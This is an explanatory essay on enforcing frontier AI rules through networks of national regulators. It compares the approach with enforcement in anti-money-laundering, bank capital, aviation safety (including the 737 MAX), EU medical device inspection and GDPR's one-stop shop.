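# Enforcing frontier AI rules through national regulators and their international networks

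## What does it mean to enforce AI rules through a network of national regulators?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, the developer's revenue, or both. A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Regulating them is difficult because a rule can cover many countries, but the officials who can search an office, demand a document or levy a fine mostly work for only one.

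One approach is to agree on common rules and have each state enforce them. The rule-setter, which can be a union of states, a treaty conference, a federation or a standards body, writes the rules. National regulators, meaning public agencies with legal power to investigate, order or fine within one state, apply them to companies. The regulators share information, review one another's work and sometimes accept one another's inspections. Governments already use versions of this approach to supervise banks, airlines and money-laundering controls.

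### Four tasks that need not sit together

Scholten, Luchtman and Schmidt (2017), in *The proliferation of EU enforcement authorities*, divide enforcement into monitoring (routine supervision, with no suspicion needed), investigating (gathering evidence once there is some suspicion) and sanctioning (the formal response to a violation). They treat norm-setting, or writing the rule, as separate from enforcement. For frontier AI, a slightly different division is more useful: writing a rule, checking compliance, deciding whether there was a breach, and imposing a sanction.

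Suppose a rule required AI models to be tested for dangerous cyber capability before release. Somebody would have to define which models the rule covers, what counts as dangerous and how hard the testers must try. An international standards body could do that without power over any company.

Checking compliance takes people who can run or repeat the test. They might work for a regulator in another country, a private auditor, or an AI institute in the developer's own country (a government body that tests advanced models, usually without enforcement powers).

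An agency or court decides under its own law whether the developer broke the rule, for example by running an inadequate test or releasing the model before finishing the test. It may rely on evidence that foreign officials collected.

A sanction is effective only where the company has assets, staff or customers. A regulator in a large market could therefore fine a company whose model its own staff had never examined, while the institute that found the problem could only report it.

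### Networks of officials

Political scientists call the phone calls and meetings that would connect these tasks "transgovernmental relations". Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, used the term for direct dealings between sub-units of different governments that cabinets and chief executives do not control or closely guide. The definition covers a bank supervisor calling her counterpart abroad about a bank they both oversee, but not two presidents launching an initiative at a summit.

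Scholars mostly lost interest in the subject in the 1980s. According to *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy* (2003), by the American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, they returned to it in the 1990s, partly because financial regulators had formed bodies such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. These bodies were legally unusual because states had not created them by treaty and they had no legal personality. Slaughter's *The Real New World Order* (1997) had already given the trend its best-known formulation, that the state was separating into courts, agencies and legislatures, each dealing with its counterparts abroad.

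Her later book, *A New World Order* (2004), sorts these networks into three kinds. Officials in an information network swap data, training and codes of good practice. In an enforcement network they help one another apply existing law, and in a harmonisation network they bring their rules into line. Slaughter warns that these activities overlap considerably. Under the invented cyber rule, regulators would share information by circulating test methods and results, cooperate on enforcement by passing evidence from whoever ran the test to whoever can issue the fine, and harmonise their rules by agreeing on what counts as a proper test.

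According to Slaughter, a network draws its strength from combining soft and hard power. Officials can only persuade their foreign counterparts, because no regulator can give orders to a foreign one, but at home each has the enforcement powers that domestic law provides. A network's effectiveness therefore depends on its members' domestic powers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized this early. When it signed cooperation memoranda with foreign regulators that lacked the necessary powers, it generally asked them to obtain legislation.

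Slaughter summarises a study of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who found that rules spread through such networks from stronger states to weaker ones. American agencies ran courses for hundreds of foreign officials, who took American methods home. Raustiala also found that networks build regulatory capacity in weak states, and he argued that the resulting convergence can open the way to formal treaties later. In his view, how far regulators converge depends on how dominant one agency is. The SEC had no rival in securities, while American antitrust officials faced growing competition from the European Commission. Frontier AI looks more like the antitrust case, because most of the leading developers are American but the EU has written binding rules for general-purpose models, and it is not obvious whose practice would spread.

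### What a network offers that a treaty body does not

States could instead negotiate a treaty and set up an organisation to police it. Slaughter describes this as the older model, in which states implement formal agreements from the top down and put great weight on verification. Advocates of networks say they have four advantages over this model. Officials can start cooperating without waiting for ratification. They are specialists who do the same work at home. They already hold legal powers in their own countries. Governments give up little sovereignty, because no central body makes policy for them.

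Governments can use that last advantage to avoid commitment. Slaughter writes that the United States favoured networks in antitrust because it disagreed with major trading partners about the substance of the law and had much to lose in multilateral negotiations. The International Competition Network, which held its first conference in 2002, gave agencies a place to discuss merger reviews while the idea of a global competition treaty stalled.

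People who propose a treaty body for AI usually want an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for something like this. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think it is premature. They argue that AI changes too fast and raises too many different problems for one body, and that overlapping forums bring resilience because some will fail, others will do better than expected, and governments can learn from both. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) takes the same side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more neutral, but the drawbacks it lists for international coordination (constraints on sovereignty, less room to experiment, protracted negotiations) seem to be ones that networks are meant to avoid.

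Much of this case concerns governance in a wide sense, including research, standards and summits. Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model, where loose groups of engineers and companies maintain the common protocols. But internet protocols need little enforcement, because equipment that ignores them fails to connect. A developer that skips a cyber test faces no such barrier and may reach the market sooner, so someone has to detect the violation.

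Pierre-Hugues Verdier, another international lawyer, built a general objection on this kind of problem in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Verdier, 2009). He argues that networks do well at simple coordination, where everyone gains from a common approach, but badly where a rule creates winners and losers or where states have reasons to defect. National regulators answer to domestic law and politics, and the networks cannot monitor or enforce their members' agreements. He tested the argument on securities, banking and antitrust, the fields that enthusiasts cite as successes, and found these weaknesses in all three. Slaughter's evidence is not strong enough to rule out his objection. She says that nobody can support her claims about impact systematically, and that she generalises from clusters of examples.

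How well a network of national regulators can enforce AI rules therefore depends largely on which kind of problem frontier AI is. Sharing test methods looks like coordination, but ordering a national champion to delay a release looks much more like the cases in which Verdier expects defection, because the home country bears most of the loss while other countries share the benefit.

Critics also object that these networks are undemocratic because unelected technocrats settle political questions out of public view. Slaughter replies that the officials remain responsible to their own publics, though she accepts that the networks as a whole must somehow answer to a global public.

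### Home regulators, host regulators and mutual recognition

Besides talking to each other, regulators can rely on each other's work. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier 2011) defines mutual recognition as an arrangement in which each regulator accepts the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own. The home regulator is the one where the company is established or develops its product. A host regulator is one where the company sells the product, or where people use it or are harmed by it. Under mutual recognition, a company that satisfies its home regulator can enter the host's market without meeting all of the host's requirements.

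*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the host country to the home country, always subject to conditions. In the textbook example, *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur that met French standards, because a label would have protected German consumers well enough.

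The cassis ruling was about recognising another country's rules. Countries can instead keep their own rules and recognise each other's checks, so that the exporter's country certifies that goods meet the importer's rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that assessors must then learn a separate standard for every market, and companies pay for repeated tests. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded from its own agreements, especially one with the United States, that recognising checks without aligning the standards was not workable. For the cyber rule, this would mean that regulators need a common definition of an adequate test before they can sensibly accept each other's results.

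Countries can choose anything between full harmonisation and full recognition for the substance of rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer see fewer options for enforcement: the host checks for itself, the host trusts the home regulator, or, though they think it unlikely, states create a world enforcement agency. The table applies these options to the invented rule.

| Task | Each host checks for itself | Mutual recognition | Central inspectorate |
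|---|---|---|---|
| Write the cyber-testing rule | Each country, or a common rule-setter | A common rule-setter, or countries that treat each other's rules as equivalent | A common rule-setter |
| Check the developer's test | Every host regulator separately | The home regulator | The inspectorate's own staff |
| Decide on a breach | Each host regulator, under its own law | Mainly the home regulator | The inspectorate, with review by a court |
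| Impose a sanction | Each host regulator, in its own market | The home regulator; a host can withdraw recognition | The inspectorate, in all member states |

The EU has gone furthest towards central inspection. Scholten and colleagues counted one EU body with direct enforcement powers over companies in 1999 and eight by 2017. Depending on their statutes, these bodies can inspect business premises, impose fines or revoke permits. They can act in all participating states, whereas a national agency has to ask for help beyond its own border. Lawmakers tended to create them where national enforcement had gone badly or looked likely to, but none of the eight entirely replaced its national counterparts. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is another body of this kind.

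Outside the EU, nobody has comparable powers across borders. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, concludes that national regulators are comparatively strong at direct enforcement and multilateral bodies at verification. This is a judgement about feasibility, and there is little practical experience to support it yet. If it is right, the officials best placed to prove a breach will often work for a different organisation from those best placed to punish it.

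### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Few countries have a frontier developer to supervise. Kerry and colleagues noted that, at least up to the end of 2024, a few states and big technology firms held the money and data needed to build frontier models. They cite an estimate that puts total AI investment at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China, and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's inspections in exchange for having its own accepted. Most members of an AI network would be host countries only, with no inspections of home developers to offer in exchange and little to bargain with except access to their markets.

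A developer can also offer a new model over the internet in dozens of countries on the same day. A host regulator has no physical shipment to hold at the port, so its staff cannot examine the model before the public has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm may occur outside the country where a developer built the system, and that companies may relocate to escape strict rules.

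Requiring tests before a model's release is legally awkward. In the traditional division that Nicolaidis and Shaffer set out, the host country regulates the product that reaches its consumers, and the home country regulates how the product is made. A pre-release test is part of how a model is made, so a host that insists on one is regulating conduct abroad as a condition of entry to its market. Countries do this. The United States, for example, banned shrimp from boats without devices that let turtles escape, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ultimately accepted the ban, with conditions. But a host can't tell from a finished model how carefully its developer tested it, just as it can't tell from the shrimp whether the boat carried the device.

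Developers often release new versions of their models and change old ones. Kerry and colleagues call the models moving targets because their capabilities can grow after release when outside parties train them further. The model that a regulator approved in March may no longer exist in that form by June. A host relying on a home regulator's inspection has to know which version the inspectors saw and what the developer changed afterwards.

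Paperwork is not enough either. A company may record that its staff ran a cyber test and that the model failed to break into anything, but the result depends on how skilled the testers were, how long they worked, what tools they gave the model, and whether they switched off its safeguards. To judge the result, a regulator needs people it trusts to run a model evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold). It may also need deep access, which goes beyond ordinary use and can include the model's weights, its internal reasoning, versions without safeguards, training records or interviews with staff.

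One question about this enforcement model is whether national regulators will act, which we can judge from its record in other fields and so far in AI. The regulator in the developer's home country is best placed to observe the developer, but often has the strongest reasons to be lenient. Regulators in other countries where the product is used may fear losing access to it or angering a larger state.

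Enforcing AI rules through a network of national regulators depends on both their powers at home and their cooperation across borders. Of nine bodies that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes as dedicated AI regulators, five have no enforcement powers, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Regulators can sign a cooperation arrangement much more easily than they can carry out a joint investigation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, also looks for both signed arrangements that cover AI and joint investigations or other practical cooperation since 2024.

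A regulator with the will, legal authority and staff to enforce the rules may still depend on a company or a foreign government to give its experts access to an unreleased model on servers in another country.

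## How does this model work in finance, aviation and medical devices?

Regulators in older fields cannot inspect everything themselves, so they rely on one another or on private firms in two ways. They can grade one another's work and leave banks, investors or a powerful state to penalise the countries that score badly. Or they can accept inspections done by a foreign agency or a private firm. The best-developed grading system covers controls against money laundering. Cases involving aircraft and breast implants show what happens when regulators accept a poor inspection.

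### Grading countries on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has 40 recommendations on how countries should stop money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its members examine one another in "mutual evaluations", but FATF can't investigate or fine a bank.

Each evaluation grades a country on technical compliance and effectiveness, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains using Canada's results. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the laws, institutions and powers that each recommendation requires, and grade it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they check whether the system works in practice, grading 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with good laws that nobody enforces should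 therefore score well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness. Canada's evaluation, published in September 2026, rated its effectiveness "substantial" on six outcomes and "moderate" on five.

A FATF evaluation is a long process. The team usually has five or six assessors, mostly officials from other member governments, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The country sends an account of its laws and risks seven months before the team visits, and evidence that its system is effective about four months before. FATF also asks other members how well the country has cooperated with them, so a government that ignores foreign requests for evidence may see this reported in its evaluation. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) drew up for the current round, the country has to demonstrate that its system works.

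The assessors' visit takes about 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. Assessors can ask to see banks and other private bodies without a government official in the room. They then write a draft, and the country comments on two versions of it. Reviewers from other countries comment too, but they can't change the text. At least 29 weeks after the visit, the full membership discusses the report for three or four hours and adopts it. Members can order changes only by consensus, so a country that dislikes its grades has to persuade all the other members to change them.

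A country with good grades reports on its own progress after three years. If its system needs major improvements, it goes into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other members check what it reports. A country with fundamental problems can go to a special review group and then has about a year to show progress. If it doesn't do enough, FATF can put it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and its government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco came off the list in October 2026, after completing their plans and passing another visit, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). A separate blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

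FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. The country scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and was at least largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (*El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos*, 2026). Assessors counted 6,441 money-laundering convictions between 2021 and 2025. They also cited the roughly $3.1 billion in penalties that TD Bank paid after it processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without promptly reporting it.

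But they found that criminals could still hide behind American shell companies. Congress had passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but the government then exempted companies formed in the United States. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents also remain outside the main anti-money-laundering rules. FATF had already criticised the gap in ownership information in 2016. It put the United States into enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to fix the main problems. Ten years of peer review had helped to produce a law but could not stop a later administration from removing most of its effect.

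### What a place on the grey list costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how much gray-listing reduces capital inflows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, nearly all of them emerging or developing. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so comparing flows before and after listing could exaggerate the list's effect. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from data such as interest rates, growth and credit ratings. They used a method called double-selection lasso to select the variables that best predict capital inflows and, separately, those that best predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that holds both groups of variables constant.

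Listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment and portfolio investment each fell by about 3% of GDP, and other flows, such as bank loans, fell by somewhat more. In this estimate, a country is treated as affected from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. Narrowing the window to one quarter either side reduced the estimated effect to 4.8%.

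There are reasons to be careful with the headline number. Observations around a listing made up only about 0.7% of the data, and the main regression included just 28 countries that FATF had listed. In a simpler analysis of the same flows, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered. Most of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found small effects or none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and a second method that looked for a sudden drop at listing gave 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The lower range seems the safer guide because two different methods roughly agree on it, though it is still a lot of money for a poor country.

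FATF doesn't order anyone to withdraw this money, but national law gives banks a reason to act on its grey-listings. As National Law Review points out, a grey-listing does not by itself oblige American banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a listed country. But American law requires banks to assess the risks of their foreign business, and a grey-listing is an obvious factor in that assessment.

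This pressure has fallen mostly on poorer countries, and officials in the developing world sometimes ask why the rich countries that run the process are not on the list. FATF has listed a few of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and in 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on members and on countries with larger financial sectors. Enforcement in poor countries is also weak. Giles Thomson, FATF's president, said in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* that assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the least developed countries as low. Still, foreign banks are unlikely to cut back their dealings with the United States over a bad grade, because they need dollars. A similar list for AI would be least effective against the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

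### Bank capital and the EU's failing grade

Bank supervisors also review one another, but they have no equivalent of the grey list. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors do. Under its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014), reviewers compare each member's regulations with the agreed text and judge how much any deviation matters. On 5 December 2014 the Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States. A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* reports the EU's grades, and the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* reports the American ones.

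| Grade | EU (14 components) | United States (13 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |

The EU failed overall, even though the two columns look similar, because its deviations affected important parts of its banks' business. One concerned the models that large banks use to calculate the risk of their own loans. The other exempted many derivatives trades with companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge for counterparty credit risk, the chance that the other side of a contract fails to pay. According to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, every other jurisdiction the Committee had reviewed by then had passed.

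The Committee could not impose sanctions. The rating agency Fitch warned, in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014), that fixing all the main problems would mean amending the EU's capital regulation. EU lawmakers amended it in 2019 and 2024 but kept the derivatives exemption both times. They also kept a capital discount for loans to small firms, another departure from the Basel text. European companies depend heavily on bank loans, and the lawmakers answered to voters and businesses that benefited from these exceptions.

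### Airline safety and the threat of lost flights

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards and audits whether governments can enforce them, for example whether they have adequate laws and trained inspectors. ICAO publishes the results but can't stop an airline from flying. One country adds its own penalty to the common standards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep foreign airlines out of a large market. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, FAA inspectors use ICAO's standards, rather than American ones, to assess the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or share flight codes with American carriers. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* define two ratings, Category 1 for an authority that oversees its airlines to ICAO standards and Category 2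 for one that does not. Because the FAA rates the authority, even a careful airline suffers if its national regulator oversees airlines poorly.

Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996, but the FAA reassessed it in October 2018 and later downgraded it. The Flight Safety Foundation explained that Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add any. The FAA also downgraded Mexico in 2021, and until Mexico regained Category 1 in 2023, its airlines could not expand in their biggest foreign market.

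The FAA tightened the process in 2022. According to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, the FAA now freezes a country's services at their current level once it notifies that country's aviation authority of serious concerns, before any formal downgrade. It also stops accepting the authority's approvals and certifications under existing bilateral agreements, so a poor review can end mutual recognition.

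The threat only works on countries that want access. In 2013 the FAA removed countries from the list if their airlines had not flown to the United States or shared flight codes with American carriers for four years, and their authorities had had little contact with the FAA.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators use grading to judge whether a foreign counterpart is generally competent. Reliance goes further, because the regulator lets in a product that it has not fully checked. Aviation depends on reliance. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and other authorities validate the certificate with a smaller review of their own. The FAA, as the home regulator, approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it less than a month later. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, EASA examined selected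 parts of the design and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest.

The FAA had itself handed much of the work to Boeing. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, employees on Boeing's payroll approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. So when EASA relied on the FAA to protect European passengers, it was also relying on Boeing's employees. The MAX was also legally a change to an older aircraft, so Boeing did not have to certify the whole design from scratch.

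One new feature was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. In its review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA found several faults. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one sensor failure could trigger it wrongly. It could also reset and push the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it, and it could move the tail surface that controls pitch too far.

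On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the tail surface moved uncontrollably, but the fleet kept flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) gives this sequence. The two crashes killed 346 people.

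China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on 13 March, and the United States followed later that day. The FAA, as the home regulator, had the best access to Boeing and the most responsibility for the design, but it was among the last to act. The other regulators had accepted the FAA's certificate but kept the power to close their own airspace without its permission.

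The FAA then asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine its work. The panel published its findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel concluded the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority.

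AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel as writing that, with adequate FAA engagement, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". This is plausible, because no agency could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But the FAA needed enough experts of its own to recognise which parts it could not leave to Boeing, and in this case it didn't have them.

Other authorities relied on the FAA less afterwards. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but EASA carried out its own review and test flights and waited until January 2021. EASA also allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that his agency would examine more of the design of American aircraft for itself. In the United States,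 Congress passed a law in December 2020 that limited what the FAA could delegate on critical design features and set penalties for managers who interfere with employees acting on its behalf. Despite these changes, EASA and the FAA still validate each other's certificates.

### Breast implants with a valid certificate

The EU leaves inspection of many medical devices to private firms called notified bodies, each approved by a national authority. Manufacturers choose and pay a notified body, and its certificate lets them sell throughout the EU. A weak inspector in one country can therefore expose patients in all the others to unsafe devices, even though the authorities there have not individually approved that inspector.

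Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its inspector. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, so PIP could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by then.

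Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using medical-grade silicone (Taylor Wessing, 2017). German courts rejected her claim at first instance and on appeal, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or look at a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to act once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules.

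The ruling was consistent with the law at the time, but it exposed a gap in that law. An inspector had to investigate once it saw signs of trouble, yet it could choose an inspection method that was unlikely to reveal any. It was also unclear whether an inspector would be held liable for poor work. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a court in Toulon found TÜV liable to victims in 2013, while the German courts that had heard PIP cases found it not liable. A French appeal court overturned the Toulon ruling in 2015, but later French judgments went against TÜV again.

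The scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. Officials from the Commission and other member states also help assess a notified body before its home authority can approve it. But manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that inspect them.

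### Does Verdier's objection hold?

Verdier objects that networks manage simple coordination but struggle where interests diverge or someone has to enforce a rule. He was partly responding to the optimism of scholars like Slaughter. In an online symposium that opened with Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he called his article a "cautionary note". A defender of networks answered him in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). On the defender's reading, Verdier thinks governments can simply ignore networks, because informal bodies cannot make their members do anything unpalatable. The best reply is that networks have achieved a lot anyway, and the defender cites bank capital standards, mutual recognition in drug regulation, and accounting.

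The evidence from bank capital rules is mixed. The EU complied at least largely with 12 of the 14 components of the Basel Committee's standard, though nobody could force it to adopt them. That is more than one would expect if governments could ignore the Committee without consequence. But the EU fell short on two components where compliance would have been expensive for European banks and their customers, and two rounds of legislation left those gaps in place. Verdier predicted roughly this pattern. A supervisor benefits when foreign banks hold more capital, because a crisis abroad is then less likely to spread, but its own banks benefit when it is lenient with them.

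FATF's grey list is harder for him to explain away. Governments pass laws and accept outside inspections to get off it, though most would presumably rather not. But FATF depends on others to apply the pressure, mainly banks that answer to their own regulators. The FAA's safety ratings depend even more on power from outside a network, since a single state sets the penalty and could apply it alone. Both systems also work best on countries that need access to foreign markets.

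In the 737 MAX case, regulators shared an interest in preventing crashes, but the FAA also had to consider how a grounding would affect American airlines and the country's largest aircraft maker. It is hard to prove that this slowed its decision, because the FAA said it was waiting for evidence. Each authority grounded the plane under its own legal powers, with no committee coordinating them, although each new grounding made it harder for the remaining authorities to let the plane fly. The network was more useful afterwards, when foreign officials helped write a frank account of the FAA's failures. They could do so because the FAA had invited them.

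Such comparisons can't settle the argument, partly because people disagree on what counts as success. Zaring (2009), in *What Makes Networks Effective*, observed that scholars had not explained why some networks succeed and others fail, and that agencies and issues differ too much to compare easily. He tried to limit these differences by following one agency, the SEC, through the networks it had joined.

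Judging by these cases, Verdier seems right about where enforcement comes from but too pessimistic about what networks add. Officials who meet regularly can agree on a standard, find out who falls short and publish the result. That makes it easier for someone with real power to act, and harder for a government to claim that it meets the standard when it doesn't. It does little when nobody wants to confront the government at fault.

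### When it is safe to rely on another inspection

Regulators will keep relying on one another, because few have the resources to repeat every inspection. The MAX and PIP cases suggest some conditions for doing so safely.

The two sides need equivalent rules. EASA could accept much of the FAA's work because their requirements for aircraft were already close. The rules for how inspectors work need to be equivalent too. EU countries all applied the same directive to implants, but it let one inspector announce its visits and ignore the invoices, while a stricter one might have visited unannounced and checked them. For AI tests, a shared definition of a dangerous capability would be of limited use if one institute spent a day trying to elicit it and another spent a month.

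Someone also has to keep checking that the inspector is competent. The FAA had earned its reputation over decades, but that reputation did not show other authorities how few specialists it had assigned to the MAX. FATF's split between technical compliance and effectiveness is useful because a regulator may have every legal power it needs but lack the people to use it. An assessor who reads only the statutes will miss this. The EU's joint assessments of notified bodies apply the same idea to private inspectors.

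A foreign regulator can learn very little from a certificate alone, so it needs the evidence behind it, including what the inspectors examined, what they left to the company and which assumptions they accepted. The panel that reviewed the MAX found that even the FAA did not properly understand MCAS, so foreign authorities that depended on the FAA's account had little chance of spotting the problem. Sharing evidence also lets a second team find a mistake without redoing all the work. Companies will often object that the evidence contains trade secrets, so regulators need confidentiality rules in place before an emergency.

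Independence from the company is the hardest condition to meet. Boeing paid the people who approved its designs, and PIP paid the firm that inspected its factory. Banning such arrangements would be costly because companies have much of the expertise and public agencies have limited budgets. Congress instead protected the employees who approve designs from their managers, and the EU added unannounced inspections. A public agency can also be too close to a company, especially one that is a major employer in its country. Europeans made a similar complaint about data protection, where one country's regulator often led for the whole EU.

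The host regulator should keep the right to re-inspect a product or suspend it. This matters most when the other conditions fail without anyone noticing, as they did with the 737 MAX. China and EASA could not have redone the whole certification in the two days after the second crash, but they could ground the plane and examine the design later. The right is of little use to a regulator that can't bear the consequences of using it, and a small country that depends on a single foreign supplier may hesitate longer than China did.

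## What happened when one country's regulator led for all of Europe on data protection?

Data protection authorities in the EU have much less freedom to act alone than aviation authorities, each of which could close its own airspace after the second 737 MAX crash. Since 2018, EU law has given one country's regulator the leading role in supervising each company that handles personal data across Europe. For most of the big American technology companies, that regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), so a small country supervises companies whose users nearly all live elsewhere.

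### How the one-stop shop works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets common rules for the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. National authorities enforce it and sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). A case is cross-border if a company processes data in more than one country, or if the processing substantially affects people in more than one (EDPB, 2021).

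When a case affects several countries, the authority in the country of the company's main establishment, roughly its European headquarters, becomes the lead authority and the company's only point of contact. This system is known as the "one-stop shop". Authorities in the other affected countries are "concerned" authorities. A company with no establishment in the EEA has no lead authority, so each country can act against it separately.

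The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to object. They must give reasons, for example that the draft misses a breach or proposes too small a fine. If none objects, the draft binds them all. If one does, the lead authority can revise the draft or reject the objection and send the dispute to the Board. The Board then has a month, extendable by another, to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority. If it can't reach one, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority's final ruling to the company must follow the Board's decision.

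Other authorities can still handle cases that affect only their own country, take over a case that the lead declines, and order urgent measures that last up to three months.

### The WhatsApp case

In December 2018 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with other companies owned by Facebook (now Meta).

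The DPC took two years to produce a draft decision, which it circulated in December 2020 with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Authorities in Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland were among those that objected. The DPC could not agree with them and sent the dispute to the Board in June 2021. On 28 July the Board found further breaches, told the DPC to reassess the fine and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The DPC issued its final decision on 20 August 2021, with four fines totalling €225 million, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports.

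The final fine was at least four and a half times as large as the DPC had proposed, so the other regulators had real power over the outcome. They had much less power over the timing, because 24 of the case's 32 months passed before they had a draft to object to.

### The record in figures

Between 2020 and 2023 the European Data Protection Board settled nine disputes over draft decisions. Eight of the drafts came from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and the Board required changes to all eight. The most expensive change came in 2023, in a case about Meta's transfers of European data to the United States. The DPC had proposed an order to suspend the transfers but no fine. The Board insisted on a fine, and the DPC set it at €1.2 billion.

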